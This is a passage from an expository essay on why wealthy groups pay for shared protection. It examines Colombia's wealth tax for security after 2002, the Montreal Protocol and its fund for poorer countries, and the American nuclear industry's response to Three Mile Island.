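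The government could have lowered the price further at little or no cost to itself. In 1884, when it could borrow at about 3 per cent, a royal commission recommended that it lend to towns at 3.125 per cent. The Treasury was worried about the towns' existing debts and kept its rates at 3.5 per cent or more until 1897. Only 21 of the towns in Chapman's study borrowed from the Board that year. The Treasury then cut its rates, and 164 borrowed in 1899.

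*Financing sanitation infrastructure in nineteenth-century England and Wales* (Chapman, 2020), an earlier version of the study, estimated that towns would have had about 25 per cent more sanitary infrastructure by 1903 if the government had lent to them at its own borrowing cost. Ratepayers would still have repaid the loans, so this would have cost national taxpayers much less than a grant.

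## Colombia's wealth tax for security after 2002

In August 2002, four days into his term, President Álvaro Uribe decreed a tax of 1.2 per cent on the net wealth of about 420,000 people and companies to fund a war against guerrillas, paramilitary groups and drug traffickers. Unlike English ratepayers, who could vote against a sewer they found too expensive, rich Colombians had no vote on the tax. Business leaders had campaigned against any new charge, but over the next seven years many of them came to support further taxes of the same kind.

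In *Financing Security through Elite Taxation* (2012), the political scientist Gustavo Flores-Macías tried to explain this change using surveys, government documents and interviews with ministers, officials and business leaders. The elite here are the people who had to pay the first tax, about 1 per cent of the population. A much smaller group, the owners of the largest businesses and the heads of the trade associations, negotiated on behalf of the rest.

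### Kidnappings and an empty treasury

Colombia had more than 2,500 kidnappings a year between 1998 and 2002. By one estimate, about 15 per cent of them, or nearly 400 a year, involved the business community. Driving between cities was dangerous. Many of the rich were already paying for protection, but they paid the armed groups that threatened them. In large parts of the country, landowners and businesspeople paid these groups to leave their property alone. The FARC, the largest guerrilla group, called one of its demands for payment "Law 002".

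Wealthy Colombians could hire guards, as wealthy South Africans did, but guards could not make the highways safe. Flores-Macías told the podcast host Dan Banik that security differs in this way from education or health care, because a rich family can replace a bad public school with a private one. Some of his interviewees had sent relatives to Miami or California but stayed in Colombia themselves because of their businesses.

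Researchers put the economic cost of the conflict at about 2 per cent of GDP a year, and private security cost another 2 per cent. The first tax raised about 1 per cent of GDP. It was worth paying if it reduced the combined cost by a quarter, assuming the payers bore all 4 per cent, or by half if they bore only half of it. This calculation leaves out the fear of being kidnapped, which may have mattered more to the payers than the money.

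Business leaders at first supported peace talks with the FARC. But in a 1999 survey of 498 executives, more than two-thirds said they would back an authoritarian government like Alberto Fujimori's in Peru if the talks collapsed. When the talks collapsed, business leaders supported Uribe, who promised a military solution.

When Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in 2002, the government had no money for a security buildup. Public debt had risen from 21 to 53 per cent of GDP in six years, and after financial crises in Asia and Argentina the government could hardly borrow. Earlier presidents had financed security by making the wealthy buy bonds, which added to the debt because the government had to repay them with interest. A tax would raise money that the government never had to repay.

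### A tax by decree

Before Uribe's inauguration, business associations argued publicly that earlier governments had squandered their members' money, that more people should pay tax, and that the economy was too weak for a new tax. On 11 August, without waiting to persuade them, Uribe declared a state of emergency and created the tax by decree, which bypassed Congress. Opponents could then turn only to the courts, and they lost their challenges to both measures in the Constitutional Court.

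He had considered raising value added tax (VAT) or income tax, but the money would have come in slowly and many more voters would have had to pay. Flores-Macías is clear that the crisis made the government willing to tax the elite without making the elite willing to pay, so the 2002 tax on its own is poor evidence that danger makes the rich generous.

Congress approved the later taxes in the usual way.

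| Approved | Years | Rate on assets minus debts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 (decree) | 2002 | 1.2% | 169.5 million pesos (US$65,000) |
| 2003 | 2004–2006 | 0.3% | 3,000 million pesos (US$1 million) |
| 2006 | 2007–2010 | 1.2% | 3,000 million pesos (US$1.3 million) |
| 2009 | 2011–2014 | 2.4%, or 4.8% for the richest | 3,000 million pesos (US$1.4 million); 5,000 million for the higher rate |

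The first tax reached well below the very rich. It raised about 2 trillion pesos (US$800 million), or less than US$2,000 per payer. At the tax rate of 1.2 per cent, that implies an average net wealth of about US$160,000. On those figures, the higher threshold that applied from 2004 must have excluded more than four in five of the original payers.

In 2002 the tax supplied about 5 per cent of government revenue. Its share later varied between 2.5 and 5 per cent, so in some years it probably raised closer to half a per cent of GDP than the 1 per cent that people usually quote. Even so, it more than doubled the money available for military investment, since wages, pensions, fuel and other running costs took 92 per cent of the defence budget. During Uribe's first term it helped increase the number of military personnel by 36 per cent.

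From 2007 to 2010 the tax raised 7.5 trillion pesos (US$3.9 billion), which helped buy weapons, helicopters, frigates and submarines. Submarines do little to stop kidnapping, so a purpose as broad as "security" evidently gave the government wide discretion over how to spend the money.

### How the payers came round

Flores-Macías argues that three things together made the taxes possible. The security and fiscal crisis gave the government a reason to act and the emergency powers to do it. Solidarity between business and political elites then won support for the 2003 renewal, and visible improvements in security won support for the renewals in 2006 and 2009.

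The solidarity depended partly on who governed. Uribe, a conservative, gave several important ministries to businesspeople, including a former head of the Colombian Business Council. He met some of the country's richest people at the presidential palace and at an exclusive club in Bogotá to explain why he needed the tax again. A cabinet member described the result as a "gentlemen's pact" in which the government promised to spend the money only on security and to let the tax expire. The business leaders then lobbied their own associations to support the tax. This account comes from separate interviews with two anonymous ministers several years later.

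The same connections also helped business leaders try to avoid the wealth tax. In June 2003 fifteen of them agreed with the finance minister to raise the money through VAT instead. Congress then approved a 2 per cent tax on basic goods and services such as milk, fruit and public transport. The Constitutional Court struck it down in September, and a package of spending cuts failed in a referendum the following month. In December Congress passed a wealth tax at a quarter of the original rate, which the business leaders accepted. The same law let companies deduct up to 30 per cent of the profits they reinvested.

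Scholars had disagreed about whether a united elite is easier to tax. Evan Lieberman found that cohesive elites in South Africa accepted taxes that divided elites in Brazil resisted, while Tasha Fairfield found that united business groups in Chile were better at blocking them. Colombia's experience supports both views, because the meetings where Uribe asked for money also gave the payers a chance to bargain over the amount.

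In surveys of 1,872 members of the Colombian Agricultural Society, more considered security good than bad by the end of 2003, and the balance kept improving. Congress renewed the tax in 2006 with more than two-thirds of the vote. Leaders of several business associations told Flores-Macías that better security had made it hard for them to oppose the renewal in 2009.

In his history, the three conditions seem to have come one after another rather than all at once. In 2002 the government had no results to show and little support from business, and by 2006 the emergency had eased. The later journal version, *Financing Security Through Elite Taxation* (2014), suggests one way they could be connected, since people probably went on judging security against their memory of the crisis. But four taxes in one country are too few to show that all three conditions were necessary.

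### Making promises to people who distrust the government

The vice-president of the Business Council said its members had no idea whether earlier governments had spent their money as intended. The government needed ways to make its promises believable.

One step was to earmark the tax for security, though only informally, because Colombia's constitution forbids earmarking taxes except for social programmes. The government named the tax after its security policy, published reports on what the money had bought, and relied on Uribe's word. Even with a legal earmark, as Flores-Macías acknowledged to Banik, a government can give the new revenue to the army and quietly move the same amount of ordinary revenue out of the army's budget.

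Business leaders therefore wanted to see the spending for themselves. The government created an Ethics and Transparency Commission, whose members included companies, business associations, university presidents, the attorney general and the comptroller general. It met several times a year in different parts of the country. One business leader said that members could see the new equipment and question local commanders about progress. Members could tell from these visits that the army had bought a helicopter, but not whether it would have bought one without the tax.

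The time limit let payers try the policy before committing to it. Suppose a tax costs a payer 2 a year. The payer thinks the policy has a 40 per cent chance of working, which would be worth 3 a year, and will otherwise be worth nothing. Under a permanent tax, the payer expects to lose 0.8 a year, or 12 over fifteen years. If the tax ends after three years unless the policy has worked, the payer expects to lose 2.4 during the trial and gain 4.8 over the next twelve years, and so should accept.

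That depends on the government letting a failed tax expire. In this example, the payer should refuse if the chance of the government renewing it anyway is greater than one in six. Flores-Macías himself told Banik that security taxes rarely disappear once adopted, and he called the promise that they will be short-lived an illusion. The rich could not trust the government to end the tax, which is the reverse of the problem in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, where the poor could not trust the rich to keep paying.

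### Ways around the tax

Because so few people owed the tax, it was fairly simple to collect, and anyone who failed to pay faced a penalty of 160 per cent of the amount due. But the largest investors could legally avoid the tax. A 2005 law let them sign contracts that froze the rules in force when they invested, in return for a fee of 1 per cent of the investment. By the end of Uribe's presidency, 67 companies had signed, and the contracts cost the government about 10 per cent of the tax's annual revenue. The congressman Simón Gaviria complained that they had made the tax discretionary.

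Hidden wealth is harder to measure. In *El impuesto al patrimonio partiría de valores líquidos de $5.002 millones*, Acosta Argote (2026) reports that a tax bill that year offered a special 15 per cent rate to people who had concealed assets or invented debts. The government presumably thought enough people had done this to justify the offer.

### Safer, but because of what?

Recorded kidnappings fell by about nine-tenths between 2002 and 2010, and murders by nearly half. It is hard to tell how much the tax contributed to this improvement. All of Colombia had the same army and president, so nobody can compare districts that paid with districts that did not, as Gallardo-Albarrán and Kappner could compare German towns.

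Other things changed in the same years. US military aid to Colombia, under Plan Colombia, began before the tax, and as it declined, some of the tax revenue merely replaced it. Thousands of paramilitary fighters also laid down their arms under an agreement with the government. Farmers' mood began to improve early in 2002, before Uribe took office, so the tax cannot explain the start of the recovery.

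The tax probably helped improve security. The army grew quickly, the government had no other obvious way to pay for it, and a larger force could guard more roads. Flores-Macías points out that the tax's actual effect mattered less for its political survival than the belief that it was working. The payers' later enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence of what the tax achieved.

### The people who bore the cost

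Soldiers were under pressure to show results, and the army offered rewards for killing guerrillas. Some soldiers murdered civilians, many of them poor young men, and presented the bodies as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these cases "false positives". In 2021 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a court created under the government's peace settlement with the FARC, estimated that soldiers had killed at least 6,402 people this way between 2002 and 2008.

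The tax helped the army to expand in those same years, under a policy that the payers had asked for, although it did not create the rewards and it would be wrong to blame the payers for particular murders. Their oversight was badly suited to noticing the crimes. Members of the commission could count helicopters and ask commanders how the war was going, but a commander who falsely reported killing guerrillas would have seemed successful. Companies, universities and national officials had seats on the commission, but the communities where the army was fighting did not.

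The people who paid the tax mostly got the protection they wanted. Safer roads were a public good, but the larger army also endangered people whom soldiers might kill for a reward. Surveys of business confidence don't measure the harm to the families of those killed.

### When a crisis was not enough

Latin American elites had refused to pay in worse emergencies than Colombia's. The *Introduction* to Flores-Macías's 2022 book, *Contemporary State Building*, reports that Peru's legislature rejected a tax on the rich in 1880 while a Chilean army was approaching Lima. The government then tried to borrow 10 million soles from the public but raised only 1 million, mostly from poorer people. The sociologist Miguel Centeno thinks the region's elites cared little which state ruled them, as long as it was no stronger than the last one.

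Recent crime gives a broader test. If danger were enough, the most violent countries should have been the likeliest to tax their elites for security. Around 2014 Honduras had 104 murders a year per 100,000 people, and it did adopt such taxes. But Venezuela had the next highest rate, 58, and never tried. El Salvador and Colombia both had a rate of 44, yet El Salvador's first attempt failed. In Guatemala, with 40, negotiations collapsed. Costa Rica was far safer than any of these, and in 2011 it introduced a flat tax on companies to pay for public safety. (These rates are only a rough guide, because some of the taxes were several years old by then.)

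Flores-Macías argues that elites accept a security tax only when the crisis affects them personally and business and government then have strong enough links to reach a deal. Mexico's experience supports the first part of this argument. Its security deteriorated badly, but the violence affected its elites less than elites elsewhere, and the national government never proposed a security tax. Some Mexican states did adopt one. In the northern city of Monterrey, business leaders who thought the government incompetent to run a police force used their companies' personnel departments to recruit a new one for the state and insisted on better pay.

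El Salvador is the best evidence for the second condition. The same left-wing party, which grew out of a guerrilla movement, governed during both attempts to pass the tax. Under President Mauricio Funes, business leaders refused to pay despite extreme violence, because they expected the government to waste the money or spend it on something else. Under his successor, Salvador Sánchez Cerén, the party formed a coalition with parties of the right, relations with business improved, and a tax passed. Business still bargained it down so that the middle classes paid part of it. But murders also reached a new peak in 2015, the year the tax passed, so greater fear may explain some of the change.

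Costa Rica's government was also left of centre. It struggled to win the trust of business, which may be why its tax was less targeted at the rich. Flores-Macías thinks right-of-centre governments do better because the rich trust a conservative president to protect their interests.

The comparison supports his view that a crisis alone is not enough. It is less convincing about links between government and business leaders, partly because it covers so few countries and partly because links are hard to measure separately from their results. If the two sides have just agreed on a tax, an observer will naturally conclude that they were on good terms. Colombia is still a demanding case for any such theory. *Colombia's Targeted Security Taxes* (2022), a chapter in the same book, describes its elites as among the least likely to invest in a stronger state.

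### Fear of unrest and the fairness of war

Dan Slater's *Ordering Power* (2010) describes a similar pattern in South-East Asia. In Malaysia and Singapore, wealthy groups that had lived through left-wing and ethnic conflict in the cities supported authoritarian governments strong enough to tax them. Elites in the Philippines mostly faced rural rebellions that they thought the government could contain, and kept resisting taxes. As Flores-Macías summarises the theory, elites act together when a threat seems both permanent and unmanageable. He adds that borderline cases are hard to classify.

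Slater's theory fits the executives who would have accepted a Colombian Fujimori. It doesn't explain as well why the same executives refused to pay in 2002, when the threat could hardly have looked worse. Slater's elites also harmed other people in securing their own safety, because the strong states they paid for restricted everyone's political freedom.

*Taxing the Rich* (2016), by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, puts much less weight on fear in its account of Europe and North America. They argue that very high taxes on the rich followed wars fought by mass armies. When a government had conscripted ordinary men, people could reasonably argue that the wealthy, who risked less and sometimes profited from the war, should pay more to make the sacrifice equal.

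Colombia was expanding a professional army, and its rich were buying a service more than they were compensating other people for their sacrifices. In 2003 the government appealed to fairness to spread the burden across society rather than to place more of it on the rich. It asked all parts of society for comparable sacrifices while proposing higher VAT, a tax on pensions and lower taxes on companies that reinvested their profits. Taxes on the rich rose far higher in wartime Europe and North America than they ever did in Colombia. An elite that pays for its own protection can stop when it has bought enough, a limit that doesn't apply when the tax is justified by fairness.

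### The temporary tax in 2026

Later governments kept renewing the tax and widened its purpose. The tax for 2011 to 2014 paid for disaster relief as well as the armed forces. In 2022, under the left-wing president Gustavo Petro, Congress made a wealth tax on individuals permanent. This fits poorly with the idea that the rich will accept such taxes mainly from right-wing governments, although Petro was extending a tax that had existed for twenty years, and he needed votes in Congress more than the taxpayers' approval.

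The permanent tax applies to net wealth of about 3,771 million pesos (roughly US$1.2 million) or more, according to Blu Radio's *Colombianos podrían dejar de pagar importante impuesto*. It raised 1.32 trillion pesos between January and October 2026, according to Martínez Arévalo's *Ponencia de Ley de Rescate económico propone eliminar el impuesto al patrimonio* (2026). That is less than the first tax's revenue in 2002, even before allowing for inflation. A separate wealth tax on companies was still before the Constitutional Court in late October (Las2orillas, *Impuesto al patrimonio empresarial*, 2026).

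Petro's successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, took office in August 2026 and made abolishing the tax his first pledge (Cruz 2026, *Colombia's New President Says the Wealth Tax Will Go*). His government's bill of 29 October would raise the threshold to about 5,002 million pesos in 2027 and end the tax after 2030. In November the Centro Democrático, the party Uribe founded, also called for abolition (Trujillo Velásquez 2026, *El Centro Democrático propone eliminar el impuesto al patrimonio*).

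Accounts of the congressional committee's report in early December differ. Martínez Arévalo writes in the headline that it would eliminate the tax, while Pulzo's *Amarga sorpresa para el impuesto de renta* describes it as keeping the tax from 2027 to 2030, at rates of 0.5 and 1 per cent. Both would be right if abolition began in 2031, as in the original bill. Congress had not yet passed anything.

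Colombia has a conservative president who promised to restore security, and violence is rising again. América TeVé's *Violencia, alianza con EEUU y recortes* (2026) cites a count of 323 drone attacks between January and September, 95 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. Similar conditions helped produce a wealth tax in 2002, but there are now plans to abolish the current one. Its revenue is no longer promised to the army, so taxpayers who want more security have little reason to defend it. The danger may also feel less personal, because armed groups are strongest in contested areas where the state has little control. A business owner in Bogotá may worry less about those areas than about being kidnapped on the road out of the city.

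## The ozone treaty and its fund since 1985

Wealthy Colombians who feared kidnapping could send their relatives to Miami, but nobody could move away from ozone loss, because the ozone layer surrounds the planet and the gases that damage it spread everywhere. In the late 1980s governments and chemical companies agreed to give up some of those gases, although most of the harm scientists expected was still decades away.

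Two elites made the decisions. The governments of the rich industrial countries could make or block a treaty because their countries used most of the ozone-depleting gases. A handful of chemical companies produced these gases, and the largest was the American firm DuPont. Taxpayers in rich countries and people who bought refrigerators and air conditioners paid much of the cost.

### How a safe gas became a dangerous one

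Manufacturers first used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators because the alternatives were poisonous or flammable. They later used them in air conditioning and, most of all, as propellants in spray cans.

CFCs hardly react with anything, which makes them safe in a kitchen but also lets them last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there splits off a chlorine atom. The chlorine takes one of the three oxygen atoms in an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. It then loses that atom to a loose oxygen atom and can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts.

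The chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed this mechanism in 1974. Only three years earlier, other scientists had linked ozone loss to skin cancer, estimating that a 1 per cent loss would cause 7,000 more cases a year (Sunstein, 2007, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*).

According to the OECD, a given quantity of an ozone-depleting gas does the same damage wherever it is released. A country that banned CFCs would therefore protect foreigners as much as its own people, and would still suffer from what foreigners released. People could protect themselves a little by covering up, but they could not protect their crops that way. In 1987 newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the American interior secretary, preferred hats, sunglasses and sun lotion to a treaty, and he was widely ridiculed.

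### Spray cans first

The companies fought the hypothesis. A senior DuPont executive told a Senate panel that it was "purely speculative", and industry representatives argued that a few more years of research would do no harm. Many American consumers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half anyway, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in all but essential sprays. Giving up the sprays was easy because people could switch to a pump or a roll-on deodorant.

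European governments faced the same danger and mostly refused to act. Sunstein attributes this to an indifferent public and to companies with money at stake. CFC exports earned Britain substantial foreign currency, and the British government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest CFC producers. Europe soon overtook the United States as the main source of CFCs.

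American resolve also weakened. In 1982 members of the US delegation to the international talks said that, knowing what they now knew, they would not have banned aerosols in 1977. A year later the United States began pressing for a worldwide aerosol ban, which would have cost it almost nothing because it already had one. Europeans had reason to be suspicious of a proposal that left the sacrifice to them.

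### The hole and the treaty

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone above Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. This "hole" gave the public something to picture. In 1986 a large international assessment concluded that continued growth in CFC use would cause heavy ozone losses.

The American government was still divided. The White House budget office doubted that strict controls were worthwhile, while the EPA wanted them. The Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask President Ronald Reagan for an immediate freeze, a cut of at least half and the eventual elimination of the chemicals.

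On 16 September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Governments acted mainly on a forecast of ozone loss, although the hole surely made the forecast harder to dismiss. Later amendments turned the cut into a complete phase-out.

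Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN body that serves the treaty. The remaining uses tend to be those without a good substitute. For example, aircraft still carry halon 1301 to put out fires because nobody has found an effective alternative, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

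### Why acting alone would have paid

Sunstein argues that the United States led the negotiations because the treaty was an extremely good bargain for Americans. The President's Council of Economic Advisers concluded in a study that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, by either the industry's or the EPA's cost estimates. Both the Council and the EPA expected ozone depletion to cause more than five million additional skin cancer deaths by 2165.

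The best-known dollar figures come from the EPA. The economist Scott Barrett used them in his book *Environment and Statecraft* (2005), and Sunstein follows him.

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The United States cuts CFCs alone | about $1.4 trillion | about $21 billion |
| All countries carry out the treaty | about $3.6 trillion | about $21 billion |

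These figures are in 1985 dollars. If the United States cuts alone, the benefit is smaller because other countries go on releasing CFCs, but it is still more than sixty times the cost. American negotiators therefore did not need to wait for other countries to promise cuts, but they had an excellent reason to seek those promises, because the other countries' cuts were worth another $2.2 trillion to the United States. Under the payment test from the first section, the United States could pay for its whole programme and still gain, because the loss was so large and private escape so limited.

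The benefits depend heavily on how much weight the analysts gave to people not yet born. Economists usually apply a yearly discount rate, which makes a future harm count for less than a present one. Seen from 1988, a harm of $1 million in 2100 counts as about $109,000 at a rate of 2 per cent and only about $1,500 at 6 per cent. The analysts chose a fairly low rate. They also had to put a money value on each life saved and guess how fast CFC use would grow without controls. The benefits of acting alone would still have covered the cost if they had been 98 per cent smaller, so the analysts could have been far off without changing the conclusion.

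The low rate also makes it harder to call the decision selfish. Few of the officials who approved the treaty could expect to benefit much from it, since most of the deaths they hoped to prevent would occur after they had died. Sunstein acknowledges that the choice may reflect some altruism towards later generations, though only towards Americans. The treaty was in the national interest of the United States, but officials had to care about that interest to act on it.

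### Did the calculation decide anything?

Benedick, the chief American negotiator, whose account Sunstein relies on, called the Council's study a major break in the dispute within the government. But a post on Roger Pielke Jr.'s Blog (2012) disputes that cost-benefit analysis produced American policy. The order of events gives this doubt some support. Consumers gave up sprays in the 1970s, the EPA banned them in 1978, and the government was asking for international controls by 1983, all before the study.

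In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, a published reply to Sunstein, Magraw also questions the method and what motivates the United States in such negotiations. Sunstein's argument is easier to defend if it is about the size of the gain more than the influence of a particular document. One study he cites found that even a rough comparison without dollar figures would have justified regulation. The formal study probably did most to silence the budget office.

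Many countries reduced their CFC emissions before the treaty took effect, and by more than it required, which also supports the view that some gained by acting early. Some may simply have been preparing for rules they knew were coming, but a country that expected to lose by cutting would have had good reason to wait until the deadline.

### DuPont changes its mind twice

DuPont first changed its position in 1986, when it supported an international freeze on CFC emissions as a precaution while still denying any imminent hazard. It opposed deep cuts until 1988. On 4 March that year, its chairman told three senators that the science did not justify drastic reductions. On 15 March, an expert panel set up by NASA reported that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole and that ozone had also declined elsewhere. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

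The timing is the best evidence that the science mattered, because no new law or breakthrough in substitutes came in those twenty days. DuPont had also promised in the 1970s to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health, and the senators had reminded the company of this promise.

Scientific evidence explains the first change less well. DuPont had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when a new administration made regulation unlikely, and it resumed the search in 1986, when controls seemed likely again. This suggests it paid close attention to what governments might do. The Senate had approved the treaty ten days before DuPont's announcement, although the treaty was not yet in force. DuPont could therefore expect American use of CFCs to halve, and was deciding how quickly to leave a market that governments had agreed to shrink.

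DuPont probably worried more about its reputation than about lawsuits. Sunstein thinks public relations played a significant part, especially since CFCs were not very profitable. Fear of lawsuits may have added to the pressure, because a company that kept selling CFCs after the NASA report would have looked reckless in court. But a patient would have found it very hard to prove that a particular skin cancer came from thinner ozone, let alone from DuPont's share of the gases.

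He also thinks American companies probably expected to profit from substitutes. Suppose a kilogram of CFC sells for 1 dollar and a substitute costs 3 dollars to make. Hardly anyone will buy the substitute while CFCs are on sale. If governments ban CFCs everywhere, customers must pay more than 3 dollars, and the company with the best substitute may earn more than it did before. This explanation fits well with DuPont's warning that as many countries as possible should join the treaty, so that rivals could not produce CFCs elsewhere.

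European officials went further and suspected that American firms had secretly perfected their substitutes. That is hard to reconcile with the chairman's letter of 4 March, because a company with a substitute ready to sell would have had little reason to argue against the deep cuts that would create its market.

No single motive explains both changes. Regulation gave DuPont a reason to develop substitutes, and having substitutes to sell meant it would lose much less money by accepting the NASA panel's findings. When Hamburg's merchants received warnings about cholera, they had nothing to sell in place of the trade they would lose.

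DuPont's decision also cost it less than it might seem, because it phased out production over years, and limits on supply tend to raise the price of what a company can still sell. Congress taxed CFCs from 1990, partly to recover some of this windfall.

### Making it expensive to stay outside

The OECD describes ozone as a case where nobody has enough incentive to protect what everyone needs, while Sunstein denies that the United States faced such a problem. Both can be right, because a country with many people at risk and a large share of world emissions could gain by acting alone. But a small or poor country would bear the full cost of its own cut and receive very little of the benefit, so it would do better to let others protect the ozone layer.

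A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could even profit from the members' efforts. Once members stopped making CFCs, factories could open in a country outside the treaty and supply the whole world. The Protocol therefore restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them and exporting CFCs to them, and later had to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

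An invented example shows how such rules can change a country's decision. Suppose giving up CFCs would cost a country 4 more than it would gain from its own cut, and that its trade in the affected goods earns it 10. If 40 per cent of that trade is with members, staying out costs it 4. Joining costs it 10, made up of 4 for giving up CFCs and 6 in lost trade with non-members, so it stays out. If members account for 80 per cent of the trade, staying out costs 8 and joining costs 6, so it joins.

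Each country does better to wait until membership reaches 70 per cent. After that, each new member gives the remaining countries another reason to join. The Protocol could not take effect until countries responsible for about two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no country had to impose trade restrictions as part of a tiny group. This solves the problem of the ten wealthy people in the first section, any of whom could refuse to pay and still enjoy the protection.

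The threat was believable because the members would lose little by carrying it out. They were giving up CFCs anyway, and their manufacturers wanted protection from cheaper foreign rivals.

Trade restrictions are less effective against a country that joins and then breaks the rules. In November 2026 the members were still trying to explain why the atmosphere contained more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the treaty also covers, than countries' reported emissions could account for. They agreed to encourage governments to share their measurements voluntarily, but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions with few of them.

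### Paying poorer countries to join

Poorer countries had done little to cause ozone depletion, and many of their people were only beginning to buy refrigerators. China and India did not sign the treaty in 1987. If their people had bought cheap refrigerators that used CFCs, they could eventually have undone much of what the rich countries achieved.

The Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined, which both had done by 1992.

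In the invented example, a grant of 3 towards the cost of switching would lower the tipping point from 70 to 55 per cent of trade. Grants and trade restrictions therefore reinforce each other. They began at nearly the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the treaty's almost universal membership.

The donors were paying for their own protection as well as giving aid. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) argues that rich countries could afford to pay poorer ones not to develop new CFC industries because the benefits of ending production far exceeded the costs, mainly thanks to available substitutes. The EPA's figures support this, showing that the United States stood to gain about $2.2 trillion from other countries' cuts. Much of that gain depended on Europe and Japan, but even a small part of it would have justified paying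 for the entire first fund.

The donors have to renew their commitment every three years. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Only $360 million of this is new money, or $120 million a year from all donors combined, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier periods. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026, so the new total is 28 per cent lower.

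It is also about half of what the treaty's technical panel had recommended. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports the panel's estimate as $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion and mentions worries about the donors' finances. The large amount left over suggests the fund had been receiving money faster than it could spend it, which makes the cut less alarming than it looks.

The fund also increasingly pays for protection against climate change. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. An amendment agreed in Kigali in 2016 requires countries to reduce HFCs, and the fund now helps poorer countries do this. Donors who joined to prevent skin cancer may have less reason to pay for these reductions.

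### What changes with climate

Climate change, like ozone depletion, is a lasting worldwide harm caused by gases from every country. But the economy depends on coal, oil and gas far more than it ever depended on CFCs, and in the 1990s companies had no substitute for these fuels that they could sell at a modest extra cost.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. Prominent estimates at the time implied that the United States would lose by complying, even if every other party did too. Sunstein does not endorse these estimates, and the economist Nicholas Stern's review for the British government put the damage from climate change much higher. But the estimates help to explain why American officials in both parties thought Kyoto was a bad deal. The Senate, which had approved the ozone treaty unanimously, had resolved 95 to 0 against any climate agreement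 that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries.

The ozone treaty's remedies for free riding are also harder to use when costs are high. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Almost every product takes energy to make, so a country that refused to trade with high emitters would hurt itself badly, and other countries might doubt that it would follow through.

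The richest countries had strong reasons of their own to want the ozone treaty. With climate change, Legal Planet points out, the most likely victims are relatively poor and cannot pay the rich emitters to stop. Rich countries may still help them from a sense of duty, but that support can be fragile. In January 2026, for example, the United States left the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, as Kommersant's *США вышли из Зеленого климатического фонда* reports.

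The Kigali Amendment is an exception because it addresses part of the climate problem at a cost closer to the ozone treaty's. Full compliance could avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100. The US Senate approved it in 2022, with support from American manufacturers who had substitutes to sell. Barrett had recommended separate agreements like this for individual gases, but the gases that cause most of the warming cost more to replace.

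## American nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made joining cheaper than staying out for most countries. American nuclear operators use insurance in a similar way. A company can hardly run a nuclear plant in the United States without belonging to the industry's own safety body, which operators founded in 1979 after Three Mile Island, the most serious accident at a US commercial reactor.

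The elite here are the electricity companies that own nuclear plants, especially their chief executives. The companies pay for the safety body and the insurance attached to it, although their customers probably bear much of the cost through electricity bills.

### How one accident hurt every operator

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The mathematician John Kemeny, who had chaired the presidential commission that investigated the accident, described the original fault as tiny and unimportant (*An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, 1979). *Three Mile Island*, an account by the nuclear company ENEC, attributes what followed to a combination of equipment failures, design problems and workers' mistakes. It also reports that the small release of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

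The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, including the living expenses of families who had left the area. Private insurers had $140 million available for the accident. The law already required every operator to contribute if the damage exceeded the private insurance. The damage never did, so other operators paid nothing towards the claims.

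The Three Mile Island accident turned the public and regulators against the whole industry, including operators that had no part in it, which damaged the industry's profits and slowed its expansion, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). The effect was even clearer in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when nearly all the country's reactors shut down for several years, regardless of who owned them.

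The best-known history of the industry's response is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1996). A company could run its own plant perfectly and still lose it because of a mistake at another company's plant. In the test from the first section, e was close to zero, because no operator could buy private protection against another operator's carelessness.

A hypothetical example shows why nuclear operators had a reason to pay for each other's safety. Suppose an accident anywhere in the country would close every reactor for two years, and a reactor earns its owner $150 million a year. Joint inspections would cut the yearly chance of such an accident from 1 per cent to half a per cent. That would be worth $1.5 million a year to the owner of one reactor, and about $142 million a year to the owners of 95 reactors combined. No owner of a single reactor would pay for a $50 million inspection programme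 alone, but every owner would gain by sharing the cost.

Competition was probably a smaller obstacle than in most industries. Many American utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so a company could teach another to run a plant safely without losing customers to it.

### A safety body run by its members

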